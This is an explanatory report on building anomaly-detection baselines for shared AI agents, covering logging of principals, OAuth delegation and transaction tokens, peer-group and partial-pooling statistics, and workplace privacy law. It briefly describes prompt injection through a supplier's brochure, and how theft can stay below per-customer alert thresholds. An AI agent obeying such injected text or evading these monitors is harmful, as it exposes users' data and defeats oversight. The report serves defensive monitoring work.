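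The perfect privacy score follows almost automatically, because the final check searches for the same strings that the score counts as leaks. A reply that gave away a salary in different words could pass the check and not be counted as a leak. Before that check, the DeepSeek model still leaked in 6.8% of cases, even though each copy served only one user. Fan and colleagues showed that fixed rules can block known restricted text without refusing authorised users, since the check never stopped a legitimate reply in their tests. But the rules work only if the harness can identify which user it is serving.

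These studies show that a company can't assume its model will stop the salesperson from getting the salary file. They don't measure the leak rate in real offices, where most requests are probably honest. When the model fails, its tool call looks normal, and a pooled baseline is worst at detecting calls like that.

### Tasks, steps and versions

Principals are not the only reason an agent's sessions differ. Auditors themselves do different jobs. Suppose half of the audit sessions are spot checks that read 165 records on average, and half are reconciliations that read 235. The difference between these tasks then accounts for 35² = 1,225 of the 1,600 in the audit variance. In the assistant's total variance, where audit sessions have a weight of 10%, the parts are:

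| Source of variation | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the two departments | 3,249 | 95.1% |
| Difference between the two audit tasks | 122.5 | 3.6% |
| Remaining variation in audit sessions | 37.5 | 1.1% |
| Variation in sales sessions | 8.1 | 0.2% |

The 95% shows that knowing the principal helps predict what is normal, but not that the principal causes the difference. Auditors read more records because audits require more, and a salesperson properly assigned an audit would also read about 200. Because principals and tasks overlap, an analyst who split the sessions by task first would attribute most of the same variance to the task.

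Some variation would remain even if the principal and the task were always the same, because the agent chooses its own steps. Yagubyan (2026) measured this variation in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* by running each of six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, such as finding an email and then scheduling a meeting with its sender. The simulated tools always returned the same output for the same input, so any differences came from the models.

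Yagubyan's first measure compares the order of tools in two runs. It counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, divides by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracts the result from 1. If one run searches, reads and sends, and another searches, reads twice and sends, the similarity is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. The average over all models and tasks was 0.87. The second measure compares the tools' arguments, such as search terms, dates and recipients. It divides the number of arguments two calls share by the number that appear in either. This similarity averaged 0.69 overall, 0.72 for clear requests and 0.52 for deliberately vague ones.

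Most differences in arguments were harmless. Runs with different spellings or search terms succeeded about as often, but runs with unusual tool sequences failed more often. The success rate was 90.2% for cases in which the tool sequence was consistent across runs and 61.2% for the rest. Monitoring tool sequences would therefore involve less random variation than monitoring arguments, but a security team would have to check the arguments to find out whose file the agent opened. The models were older ones, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and newer ones may vary less.

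A new model or a rewritten prompt can change every session at once. Suppose an update makes the assistant check its work more thoroughly, and the average sales session now reads 20 records instead of 10. That average has a z-score of 3.3 against last month's sales baseline, and more than half of the 1,800 daily sales sessions would set off an alarm. The pooled baseline would produce few extra alarms, because 20 is still below its mean of 29. Splitting the baseline therefore makes it more sensitive to changes in the agent as well as to misuse. Switching models could also change the normal spread as well as the mean. Yagubyan found that over ten runs of each task, Llama 3.3 70B used an average of 3.3 different tool sequences, while GPT-4.1 used 1.6.

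Finally, some agents don't last long enough to have a history. A system may start a new agent for each task, under a new identity, and shut it down a few minutes later. A baseline for that identity would be built from at most one session. The security team would have to track history by something that lasts longer, such as the principal, the kind of task or the program that starts the agents.

### When one baseline is enough

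Some shared agents are predictable whichever principal they are acting for. An agent that only processes invoices may receive them from employees in every department, but each time it reads the document, finds the purchase order, compares the amounts and enters a payment. Opening a personnel file would be odd no matter who sent the invoice. Like the five-command account in the Unix experiments, such an agent may well be more predictable than a person, who also answers email, helps colleagues and changes jobs. Yagubyan's results partly support this, since clear tasks gave a tool-order similarity of 0.89 and most models used only about two different sequences in ten runs.

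A pooled baseline also has the advantage of using data from every session. The invoice agent might handle 2,000 sessions in a day but only five for a given employee. By the formula for the error of an estimated standard deviation, the typical error is 1.6% with a day of pooled data and 35% with a day of one employee's data. Separate baselines justify that loss of precision only if the employees' sessions really differ.

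To find out whether they do, a company can calculate the share of the variance that lies between principals:

ρ = Var(E[X|P]) / Var(X)

For the assistant, ρ is 95% for the number of records and 78% for opening the ledger. Suppose the invoice agent reads an average of four records per session, with a standard deviation of 1 for each employee, and the employees' means have a standard deviation of 0.3. Then ρ = 0.09/1.09, or about 8%. The pooled alarm point is 7.1 records, compared with 7.0 for an average employee's own baseline. Since the number of records is always a whole number, both alarms would go off at eight.

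The cost of pooling rises with ρ. If every principal's sessions vary equally around that principal's own mean, a pooled threshold of 3 lets an average user go 3/√(1 − ρ) of their own standard deviations above their own mean. For a light user, whose mean is two standard deviations below the average of all the principals' means, the limit is (3 + 2√ρ)/√(1 − ρ):

| Share of variance between principals | Limit for an average user | Limit for a light user |
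|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 10% | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| 50% | 4.2 | 6.2 |
| 75% | 6.0 | 9.5 |
| 95% | 13.4 | 22.1 |

Pooling does little harm at 10%. At 50%, a thief using a light user's account has about twice the room the threshold was meant to allow. The problem is worse for the assistant than it appears in the table, because sales sessions vary much less than audit sessions. Its pooled alarm point of 204 records is about 65 of the sales department's standard deviations above the sales mean.

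The calculation requires enough sessions per principal, because averages over only a few sessions will differ by chance. With five sessions for each of 400 identical employees, a simple calculation would attribute about 20% of the variance to differences between employees. After 60 working days, this false share would drop to 0.3%. A company also has to repeat the calculation for each feature, since principals who read the same number of records may open very different ones.

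Even a share of zero does not rule out misuse that depends on the principal. If every employee asks an agent for their own payslip, every session reads exactly one record, so the number of records does not vary. If the agent fetches a colleague's payslip instead, it still reads one record. A better feature would be whether the payslip belongs to the person who asked. It should in every session, so a single rule could cover all 400 employees, but the detector can apply that rule only if the log names the person who asked.

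## Do the records show for whom the agent acted?

Whether a log names the person who asked depends on how the agent gets access to its tools. The log names both the agent and the person under delegation, but only the person under impersonation. If the agent signs in with its own account, the log usually names only the agent. A detector can't build a baseline for each person from a log that names only the agent.

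### Three records of the same two requests

Take the human resources officer who needs a salary history for a pay review, and the salesperson who is curious about the same file. Call them Hannah and Sam. Each asks the company assistant to open file 4417, and the personnel system writes a line in its log:

| Arrangement | Hannah's request | Sam's request |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own account | `user=assistant read=4417 ok` | `user=assistant read=4417 ok` |
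| Impersonation | `user=hannah read=4417 ok` | `user=sam read=4417 refused` |
| Delegation | `user=hannah actor=assistant read=4417 ok` | `user=sam actor=assistant read=4417 refused` |

When the assistant uses its own account, the two lines differ only in their time stamps. The security team could check who was using the assistant at each of those times, but this rarely gives a clear answer. If the 2,000 daily sessions last two minutes each and are spread over eight hours, about eight other sessions are open whenever the assistant makes a tool call. The assistant would have to send a session number with each call so that the team could match the two logs.

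Sam's request fails in the other two arrangements because the personnel system can apply his permissions instead of the assistant's. This stops some misuse without a detector, but a detector is still needed for misuse within a principal's own rights, such as a human resources employee looking up a neighbour's salary.

The specification *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, defines impersonation as one party being indistinguishable from another to the system that receives its token. If a prompt injection makes the assistant open 300 files, the log will look as if Hannah opened them. Her baseline will also mix her own work with the assistant's, like the account that two receptionists shared. The server that issued the token may have information showing that the assistant requested it, but the specification doesn't require any part of the identity system to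 have that information.

### The shared database account

Web developers faced a similar problem long before AI agents existed. Many web applications sign in to their database with a single account, whichever customer is using the site. Opening a database connection takes time, so the application keeps a few open and reuses them for different customers. The database log therefore shows only one user, whose normal activity includes reading any customer's orders at any hour. If a flaw in the site lets one customer read another's orders, the log still looks normal.

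An application can pass the customer's identity to the database in several ways. It can open a separate connection under each person's own database account, but it then loses most of the benefit of sharing connections. Oracle's database software offers proxy authentication, in which the application signs in as itself and then opens a session for a named user, so the audit log can include both. More simply, the application can attach a label, called a client identifier, to the connection before each request, and Oracle copies the label into its audit records.

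The label is easy to add, but the database can't check that it is correct. If the application fails to change it before the next customer's request, the log will name the wrong person. An agent's log can also name the wrong person if the language model fills in the principal's name in a tool call, because injected text could cause the model to write a different name. The name should therefore come from the user's sign-in, through software that the model can't alter.

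### How delegation works in OAuth

OAuth is a widely used standard that lets an application access a user's data without learning the user's password. The application presents a token, a piece of data that a trusted server issues and usually signs. The method that Jones and colleagues specify exchanges one token for another. For Hannah's request, it could work like this:

1. Hannah signs in, and the assistant receives a token with her as its subject. The token can include a `may_act` entry, which states that the assistant is allowed to act for her.
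2. The assistant sends this token to the authorisation server, together with a token that identifies the assistant itself. It also names the system it wants to use and the permissions it needs.
3. The server checks both tokens and decides whether its policy allows the delegation.
4. If so, the server issues a new token that names Hannah and the assistant. The token can be limited to one system, a few permissions and a short time.
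5. The assistant presents the new token to the personnel system, which reads both names from it.

The main contents of the new token would be:

```json
{
  "aud": "personnel.example.com",
  "scope": "personnel.read",
  "sub": "hannah@example.com",
  "act": { "sub": "assistant.example.com" }
}
```

Each entry is called a claim. The `aud` claim identifies the system that should accept the token, and `scope` lists the permissions. The `sub` claim identifies the subject, whose authority the assistant is using, and `act` identifies the actor, here the assistant.

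If the assistant sends only Hannah's token in step 2, delegation is impossible and the new token will name only her. Even if the assistant also sends its own token, the server's policy determines whether the new token names them both. The personnel system must then copy both names into its log, which the specification doesn't cover.

An agent may also call another agent. If the assistant passes Hannah's request to a payroll agent, the payroll agent can exchange the token again, and the server can put one `act` claim inside another:

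```json
{
  "aud": "salaries.example.com",
  "sub": "hannah@example.com",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payroll-agent.example.com",
    "act": { "sub": "assistant.example.com" }
  }
}
```

The outermost actor is the current one, and the most deeply nested is the earliest. Hannah remains the subject throughout. Jones and colleagues allow only the subject and the current actor to affect access decisions, and include earlier actors only for information. A detector could still use the whole chain, for example to flag a payroll request that came through an agent that normally handles travel bookings.

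The claims show whose authority the agent used, but not whose instructions it followed. If a hidden line in a supplier's brochure makes the assistant search for customers, the token will still correctly name the salesperson who asked for a summary. A thief who signs in with Hannah's password will appear as Hannah. In both cases, the security team needs other evidence, but it at least knows whose usual behaviour to compare the session with.

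### What transaction tokens would add

One request to an assistant can set off calls between many internal services. The first service may receive a token that names Hannah, but if the others call each other under their own accounts, her name disappears from their logs. Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026), in *Transaction Tokens*, propose a signed token for the whole chain of calls, which normally lasts minutes or less. These are the entries most useful to a detector:

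| Entry | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| `txn` | A unique identifier for the transaction | Required |
| `sub` | The principal | Required |
| `req_wl` | The program that requested the token | Required |
| `scope` | The purpose, stated as narrowly as possible | Required |
| `tctx` | Details that stay the same throughout, such as a file number | Recommended |
| `rctx` | Circumstances of the request, such as its internet address | Recommended |

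A detector could use `txn` to collect everything that different services did for one request, even if each call looked harmless alone. It could also compare the calls with `tctx`. If the token specifies file 4417 and one of the services opens 300 files, something has probably gone wrong. The signature lets each service check that nobody has changed the details.

The principal's name does not always prove that the principal asked for anything. A program that starts a scheduled job can request a token for a user it has chosen itself. If the token service allows it, the program can support the request with a statement it signed itself, or even an unsigned one. The name in the token's `sub` field is then only as reliable as the program that supplied it.

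A transaction token may also leave out the agent, because its `req_wl` field can refer to the gateway the request came through. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (2026), an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, adds an `actor` field for the agent and a `principal` field for the person or system that started it. A token for an agent operating independently may omit the `principal` field. Another version of the proposal identifies such an agent in the `sub` field instead.

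McGuinness (2026) points out in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent delegated actors across token types or to classify what kind of entity an actor is. A company that collects logs from several products may therefore have to translate their fields before it can build a baseline.

Transaction tokens are not yet a standard. The 30 July 2026 version by Tulshibagwale and colleagues is the eleventh numbered revision. The IETF lists it as having working group consensus and awaiting a write-up. The group aims to submit it to the IESG, the committee that approves IETF standards, in December 2026. The tokens work only within one trust domain, a group of systems under common security controls. A request that continues to another company's systems needs a separate method to carry the identities across.

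The draft also forbids services from logging a complete token, because someone who can read the log might reuse it. Services may instead log the token's contents without the signature, or a hash (a short fingerprint that can be matched with the token service's records).

### NIST's work on agent identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on the same problem. In a February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues at NIST propose linking agents to specific users for delegation, and linking each action to the agent that took it. They also want to track where an agent's prompts and data came from, which could help with the brochure attack, where the user's name is correct but the instruction came from somewhere else. They ask how an agent could log its actions and intent in a form that nobody can secretly alter.

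The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Identiverse's listing for a conference session about them. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has released a summary of the comments on an online resource hub, according to its page *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. (The page now uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", in place of "AI".) The project is still inviting comments.

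NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post based partly on the responses, reports that in the meantime many people share their own passwords with agents, at work and at home. This undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove afterwards who carried out a transaction, because the person and the agent use the same credential. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier and credentials, and binding them to the identity of the user or system that operates it.

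Agents that run on an employee's computer often have the same problem. Developers like this set-up because it is convenient, but an agent that runs under the employee's local account can impersonate the employee and use all of that account's access. Security teams also find it harder to keep a central list of these agents. NIST suggests running a local agent in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what the agent can reach.

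Another shortcut is to give an agent a long-lived API key, a secret string of text that lets software call an outside service. Anyone who obtains the key can use it, and people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. If a log records only which key was used, a reader can't tell whether the agent or a thief made the call. Even if the agent exists for only five minutes, a thief can keep using its key for as long as the key works, which may be a year.

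### Who sees which part of the activity

Even a good record may be in the wrong place. The company that supplies an agent, the organisation that uses it and the owner of each tool have separate logs:

| Party | Activity in its logs | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's provider | Sessions for all its customers | Calls that a thief makes elsewhere with a stolen token |
| Customer organisation | Its own use of the agent | Activity at other customers |
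| Platform holding the data | Calls to that platform from all customers | The person and task behind each call |
| Bank or shop | Logins and purchases under a customer's name | Whether an agent is acting |

A theft in August 2025 showed why this matters. Drift, a chat tool owned by the sales software company Salesloft, connected to customers' data on Salesforce, a platform for managing sales records. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2025) describes how thieves used stolen Drift tokens to copy large amounts of data from many companies, then searched it for passwords and keys to other services. The theft ran from 8 August until at least 18 August, and Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all active Drift tokens on 20 August. According to Google, the theft did not result from a flaw in the Salesforce platform.

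The stolen tokens were valid, and each customer had already approved the connection. A record naming Drift and the customer would have correctly identified the authority used but misidentified who was using it. Google published IP addresses and user-agent strings associated with the thieves so that customers could search their logs for them. To prevent such misuse, NIST recommends protocols such as DPoP, which require the caller to prove that it holds a secret key, so a thief with only a copied token could not use it.

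A more patient thief could stay below every customer's alert threshold. Suppose an integration reads an average of 40 records a day for each of 500 customers, with a standard deviation of 10 for each customer. A thief takes 20 extra records from each customer in one day. That gives each customer a z-score of 2, too low for an alert at a threshold of 3. The platform normally sees 20,000 reads a day in total. If customers vary independently, the standard deviation of that total is 10 × √500, or about 224, so the 10,000 extra reads have a z-score of about 45. If customers tend to be busy on the same days, the real standard deviation is larger, but the platform would still have a much better chance of noticing the theft than any one customer.

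Pooling records helps here because the thief does the same thing to everyone at once, but it would not help find the one salesperson who opens the wrong file. A provider or platform may therefore want to examine records both pooled and separately, while a customer has to rely on others for the pooled view.

Banks and shops often have even less information. If a customer gives an agent their password, the bank may see an ordinary login. NIST warns that businesses may struggle to tell such an agent from a person. An agent that checks the balance every hour, day and night, could trigger an alarm if the bank's baseline reflects only the customer's earlier behaviour. Once the baseline has adjusted to the agent, a thief's login at three in the morning may look normal. The FIDO Alliance, which develops sign-in standards, is working on agent credentials that remain tied to users, but NIST says this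 work is at an early stage. Booth and colleagues leave external agents from untrusted sources out of the first phase of NIST's project.

### The minimum record

For each tool call, a detector needs the time and at least seven other pieces of information. Hannah's request might produce this record:

| Field | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Hannah, human resources | Compare the call with her history and her department's |
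| Agent and version | Company assistant, version 12 | Recognise changes caused by an update |
| Task | Pay review, request 88120 | Find out what the agent was supposed to do |
| Tool | Personnel system, read | Measure which functions it uses |
| Resource | File 4417 | Check whose information it opened |
| Authority used | Delegated token, read-only | Distinguish Hannah's permissions from the assistant's |
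| Parent session | Session 51307 | Connect the call to the session that started it |

The version should cover both the model and the prompt. The parent session matters most for short-lived agents, which have no history of their own. A transaction identifier can't replace this field, since one long session may involve several transactions.

OAuth tokens can supply the principal, the agent and the permissions, and transaction tokens can add the purpose and the details of the request. Neither specification has a standard field for the agent's version, so the software that runs the agent has to add it. That software also has to link each call to the request that the user typed.

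An empty principal field could mean that the agent was running a scheduled job or that the software failed to pass on the user's name. The record should show which and, for a scheduled job, which person or department set it up. Otherwise, a logging fault could look like a large amount of independent work by the agent.

Storage is unlikely to be an obstacle. At one kilobyte per record, the assistant's 20,000 tool calls would take up about 20 megabytes a day. Privacy is a bigger concern, because the log would cover much of each employee's working day. Jones and colleagues suggest that a token can sometimes identify the user by a pseudonym. That is enough to build a baseline, provided each person keeps the same pseudonym and the detector has a record of their department. The company can keep the list of real names separately and let investigators see it only after an alert.

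## Would a separate baseline for each principal be enough?

Once the log records the principal, a company can keep a separate baseline for each of the assistant's 400 users. Differences between salespeople and auditors no longer inflate the threshold, so a sales session that reads 100 records stands out again. This isn't enough, because splitting the history leaves little data for each user, and a new employee has no history. A detector can use data from similar users to fill the gaps, but its results then depend on who counts as similar. Each baseline is also a profile of a person, and data-protection law limits what a company may do with it.

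### Four tool calls per cell

A detailed baseline would describe which tools the assistant uses for each principal and each kind of task. With 400 principals, 30 tools and 12 kinds of task, that makes 144,000 combinations, or cells. The assistant makes 600,000 tool calls in 30 working days, an average of about four per cell.

The calls are very unevenly spread. Suppose a typical employee gives the assistant three kinds of task, each needing five tools. That employee's 1,500 calls then fall into 15 of their 360 cells, about 100 in each, and the other 345 stay empty. Some empty cells are things the employee should never do, others are things they haven't needed yet, and nobody can tell the two apart from the log alone. If each employee has a good reason to fill one empty cell a week, an alarm for first-time combinations will go off about 80 times a day.

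Even the full cells contain less information than 100 independent calls would, because calls in the same session depend on each other. An assistant that reads a long file in 20 pieces makes 20 calls from one decision. Counting sessions is safer, and each employee has about 150 sessions in 30 working days, or 50 for each of three tasks.

Occasional users have far less history to build a baseline from. Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* quotes a healthcare security leader whose authorised users might log in several times in three months and then stay away for six months or a year. A 90-day history would be empty when they came back. The article covers a survey by the security company Abnormal AI, in which nearly half of the respondents said their organisations were not at all effective at building and maintaining baselines for agents, while about two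 in five called theirs very or extremely effective. These are the respondents' own ratings, not measurements. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), current frameworks for deploying agents don't maintain baselines across sessions, so a company would have to build this itself.

### Borrowing from colleagues

Security specialists call the lack of history for new users the cold start problem. The simplest solution is to compare a newcomer with their peer group. At the example company, the 40 auditors together have 6,000 sessions in 30 working days, so the detector has plenty of data on audits before a new auditor makes a request.

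Hawryluk, Hoeltgebaum and colleagues (2022), in *Peer-group Behaviour Analytics of Windows Authentications Events Using Hierarchical Bayesian Modelling*, tested peer groups on real logins by 7,504 people at a large company. They counted how many different machines each person signed in to per hour, fitted their models to 20 days of data, and applied them to the following seven. They took one set of groups from personnel records and had four algorithms form others from the users' behaviour. These are the shares of observations that each kind of baseline flagged:

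| Baseline | Groups from personnel records | Best groups from behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| One for everybody | 1.10% | 1.10% |
| One for everybody, by hour and weekday | 0.70% | 0.70% |
| One per group | 0.70% | 0.61% |
| One per group, by hour and weekday | 0.63% | 0.63% |
| The same, with the sign-in method added | 0.60% | 0.57% |

In the test week, which had 439,689 observations, the best baseline reduced alerts from about 4,800 to 2,500. Grouping people by personnel records helped about as much as accounting for the time. Replacing those groups with the best behavioural ones removed only about 130 more alerts.

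Fewer alerts are an improvement only if the detector still finds attacks, and the researchers could not check this because the data had no labelled attacks. The behavioural groups also did better on a separate measure of how well the models predict new data, which suggests that the groups do describe users better. But the study left out anyone with fewer than ten observations in the first 20 days, so it provides little evidence about real newcomers. It also covered people rather than agents.

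### Partial pooling

A group baseline ignores what the detector has already learned about the individual, and an individual baseline ignores the group. Partial pooling estimates a person's normal behaviour from a weighted mix of the two:

estimate = w × own mean + (1 − w) × group mean

w = n / (n + σ²/τ²)

Here n is the number of sessions the person has had, σ² is the variance of a person's sessions around their own mean, and τ² is the variance between people's means across the group. The weight w starts at zero and approaches one as n grows.

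The formula weights each source by its precision, which is one divided by its error variance. The mean of an individual's n sessions has an error variance of σ²/n. The group mean, used as a guess about one member, has an error variance of τ². If colleagues are all alike, τ² is small and the group mean gets a lot of weight, but if they differ widely, the detector should soon rely on the individual's own mean.

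Sales sessions read 10 records on average, with a variance of 9. Suppose σ² = 5 of this comes from variation within each person and τ² = 4 from differences between people. A new salesperson's first two sessions average 16 records. The weight on that person's own mean is w = 2/(2 + 5/4) = 0.62, which gives an estimate of 13.7. Its error variance is 1.5, lower than the 2.5 for the person's own mean and the 4 for the group mean.

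The alert threshold should also reflect how uncertain the estimate is. The variance of the next session around the estimate is

σ² + (1 − w)τ²

The first term is ordinary variation from session to session, and the second is uncertainty about the person's true mean. If the salesperson's sessions go on averaging 16 records, a threshold of three standard deviations changes like this:

| Sessions so far | w | Estimated mean | Margin | Alert above |
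|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10.0 | 9.0 | 19.0 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 21.4 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 15.3 | 7.0 | 22.3 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 15.9 | 6.8 | 22.6 |

A detector that left out the second term would use a margin of 6.7 for everyone. If the data followed a bell curve, it would flag about one in 79 of newcomers' first sessions instead of the intended one in 740. Hawryluk and colleagues set their threshold on the same principle as the full margin. They calculated a range that should contain 99% of new values, allowing for uncertainty in the model's parameters, and flagged anything above it.

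The wider margin also lets a thief using a new account read more records without triggering an alert. For a salesperson whose true mean is 8 records, the limit is 19 on the first day and about 15 after 50 sessions. A company might therefore restrict what new accounts can do until they have some history.

An employee who has five sessions a day reaches 50 in two weeks. For a monthly task, 50 sessions take more than four years, and by then the early ones may be a poor guide to current behaviour. Partial pooling is most useful for such rare tasks, because after six months the group's data still account for 17% of the estimate.

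A similar formula works for yes-or-no features. If a person has done something in k of n sessions, and the group does it in a share p of its sessions, the estimated probability is (k + mp)/(n + m), where m is the number of sessions the group's share counts as. Suppose auditors open the general ledger in 80% of their sessions and salespeople never do. With m = 10, a new auditor who hasn't opened it in five sessions has an estimated probability of 8/15, or 53%, so it isn't surprising when they first do. For a new salesperson the probability is zero, so opening the ledger sets off the alarm. The detector can fill the empty cells this way. Models that treat principals, tools and tasks together can borrow data more widely.

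### When the group is wrong

This depends on having the right group. Companies usually take groups from personnel records, but Hawryluk and colleagues point out that people in the same division don't necessarily use the same systems. Some employees change job titles, and others are moved to another division on paper for budget reasons but work elsewhere. The records also have gaps. Exabeam, which sells UEBA software, found that a field such as department or job title is typically filled in for 50% to 90% of users. A detector can't compare the rest with a group based on that field.

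A software vendor can't easily supply ready-made groups either. *Rising From the Ashes* (2026), a paper on AI in cybersecurity, notes that models trained on one company's users rarely transfer to another company, because each organisation has its own roles and ways of working.

People with more than one role fit no single group. An employee who splits their sessions equally between sales and audit work reads an average of 105 records, which is normal for neither department. Exabeam measures how closely a user's behaviour resembles that of each group's members and weights the groups accordingly. The weights can change as the person's work changes. For the assistant, it may be simpler to compare each session with the department that normally does that kind of task, if the log records the task.

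Groups based on behaviour can also hide a gradual attack. If a thief slowly raises the number of records that a salesperson's account reads, the algorithm may move the account into the auditors' group, where its behaviour will look normal again. Formal roles don't change with behaviour, so a company could use both kinds of group and have somebody check any account whose behavioural group no longer matches its job title.

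Group size matters too. Suppose each colleague has a 5% chance of having used a system. The chance that none of them has is 77% in a group of five and 0.6% in a group of 100, so a rule that flags actions new to the whole group will go off far more often in the small one. IBM's *Defined Peer Group* requires at least two groups of five or more users for one of its models. If an administrator changes how the groups are formed, the software has to build a new model, which takes significant time and computing power.

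Job changes are a particular problem for partial pooling. After 300 sessions, w is 0.996. If a salesperson then moves to the audit department, the new group mean has a weight of only 0.4% even after somebody updates the personnel record, and the person's baseline stays at about 10 records per session. The company has to discount the old history as well as change the group. Resetting n to zero gives the person a new auditor's baseline from the first day.

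### Should the assistant be compared with Hannah's own past?

Suppose Hannah has worked in human resources for five years, but the assistant has acted for her for only a week. Her own history might seem the obvious baseline, because the assistant uses her authority to do her job. If she handles personnel matters for the sales department, the assistant should mostly open sales staff files. A request for engineering designs would be odd from either of them.

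But an agent doesn't do the job the way she does. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) gave the same 16 office and engineering tasks to 48 human workers and four agent systems. The agents finished 88.3% to 96.6% faster, so work that takes a person an hour would take them between two and seven minutes. The people mostly worked through screens, while the agents wrote programs for nearly everything, even design tasks. These were 2025 agents, and newer ones may be faster.

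Agents averaged 34 steps and people 981, but much of that gap depends on what counts as a step. An agent could enter a whole file in one action, while a person typed it in phrases. The human figure was 5,831 before the researchers merged consecutive keystrokes and scrolls. A baseline for the number of steps would therefore not carry over between people and agents.

A list of the systems Hannah normally uses wouldn't be enough either. As Help Net Security notes, an agent may enter a system that the person who assigned the task never uses directly. For example, the assistant might query the payroll database to prepare a pay review, while Hannah always asks a colleague in payroll for the figures. The assistant may also open the wrong data for innocent reasons. When some of the agents in Wang and colleagues' study couldn't read a file that the user had provided, they fetched a different one.

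The choice of unit can decide whether a feature is comparable. Hannah might open 12 personnel files in three hours, and the assistant might open the same 12 in a minute. The rate rises from 4 files an hour to 720, but the number of files stays the same. As she delegates more, her own count will fall and the assistant's will rise, so the sum of the two should be steadier than either. Features therefore carry over to different degrees:

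| Feature | Carries over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whose files, and what kind of data | Mostly | Hannah's job determines them |
| Recipients of messages | Mostly | She deals with the same people |
| Number of different files per task | Partly | An agent may check all the files where she would check a sample |
| Systems and tools | Partly | The assistant may go directly to the source |
| Time of each tool call | No | The assistant can work at any hour |
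| Speed and number of steps | No | The assistant works in a different way |

Hannah makes the request herself, even when the assistant does everything that follows. Unless she has scheduled the task, the time, place and device of her sign-in should fit her habits. A sign-in from a new country at three in the morning is suspicious, but a tool call at that hour may only mean that the assistant is finishing a long job.

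Partial pooling can determine how much weight Hannah's history should get in the assistant's baseline. Her own average replaces the group mean, and τ² becomes the average squared difference between what people do by hand and what the assistant does for them. The company can estimate τ² from employees with long histories of both. With σ² = 5 and τ² = 0.5, Hannah's history gets as much weight as ten of the assistant's sessions. For a feature such as speed, τ² might be 500, and her history would get a hundredth of the weight of one session.

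The log must also keep the two histories separate, or Hannah's baseline will adjust to the assistant, as the bank's baseline did to its customer's agent. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) describes automated activity so steady over long periods that a learned model comes to treat it as normal, although no person could work that way.

### A baseline is also a profile of a person

A baseline for Hannah shows when she works, whose files she opens and how much she relies on the assistant. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its UK version apply to such records. *Data protection and monitoring workers*, from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, explains what employers must do. The Article 29 Working Party, an EU advisory body, covered many of the same topics in a 2017 opinion on data processing at work.

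An employer first needs a lawful basis. Both bodies say that consent is seldom valid at work, because employees may not feel free to refuse. The most likely basis for security monitoring is the employer's legitimate interests, for which the ICO sets three tests:

1. Purpose: does the employer have a legitimate interest, such as protecting personnel files?
2. Necessity: does the employer need this monitoring to achieve it?
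3. Balancing: do the workers' interests, rights and freedoms override the employer's interest?

Necessity may be the hardest test for a separate baseline per principal to meet. The Article 29 Working Party gives prevention much more weight than detection, and says an employer should block prohibited use where it can instead of monitoring everybody. If the personnel system can refuse Sam's request because he lacks permission, the company has a weak case for profiling him to detect the same request. It has a stronger case for profiling him to detect misuse that permissions can't stop.

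Article 35 of the GDPR (*Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2016) requires an impact assessment before any processing that is likely to result in a high risk to people's rights and freedoms. The ICO says in *Specific data protection considerations for different ways or methods of monitoring workers* that monitoring network traffic may be high risk, particularly if the employer analyses it to make inferences about workers. A company that builds behavioural baselines from an assistant's logs is making such inferences, so it should expect to need an assessment. The ICO already recommends one for tools that protect against data loss and outside threats, though it is reviewing that page because of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

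A security baseline would also show which employees are slow or ask the assistant for help with simple work, and managers might want to use it for performance reviews. The ICO allows an employer to reuse the data for a new purpose only if that purpose is compatible with the original one, the workers consent, or the law clearly requires or provides for it.

The employer must also collect no more data than it needs and keep it no longer than necessary. Partial pooling makes this easier, because for each person and feature it needs only the number of sessions and their mean, which the system can update after every session. The system could then delete the details of ordinary sessions. The Article 29 Working Party similarly recommends that equipment that inspects encrypted traffic store logs only when it detects an incident. But investigators would have few records to examine if they discovered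 a theft months later. The law sets no fixed retention period, so the employer has to choose one and be able to justify it.

Leaving out the text of requests only partly protects privacy. The Working Party warns that metadata can be as revealing as content. For example, a log entry showing that an employee asked the assistant to write to occupational health may reveal an illness. An employer needs a further legal condition to process some categories of data, including health and trade union membership.

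Workers have a right to know about the monitoring, except in very rare cases, and can usually ask for a copy of their data. If the employer relies on legitimate interests, they can also object, though the employer can refuse if it has compelling reasons. The ICO warns that analytics can lead to incorrect inferences about people, and says workers should be able to see and challenge the results. Newcomers especially need this under partial pooling, because their baselines depend largely on what their colleagues do.

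According to the Article 29 Working Party, monitoring also puts pressure on employees to conform so that nobody mistakes their behaviour for an anomaly, and it can discourage them from reporting wrongdoing. An employee collecting evidence of fraud may well open an unusual number of files outside their normal work, as a thief would. If the alert goes to the employee's manager, it could expose them to the person they were about to report. The ICO's advice to restrict monitoring data to those who need it is a reason to send such alerts to a small security team instead.

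## How can principal, tool, data and time be modelled together?

With a separate baseline for each principal, most of the assistant's principals have too little history for most tools. A single model for everybody can still tell principals apart if it scores combinations of principal, tool and resource instead of accounts. It uses everybody's records to estimate how often each combination should occur. For example, payroll reads and requests from the sales department are both common in the assistant's log, but a salesperson's payroll read is rare.

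### Separating circumstances from behaviour

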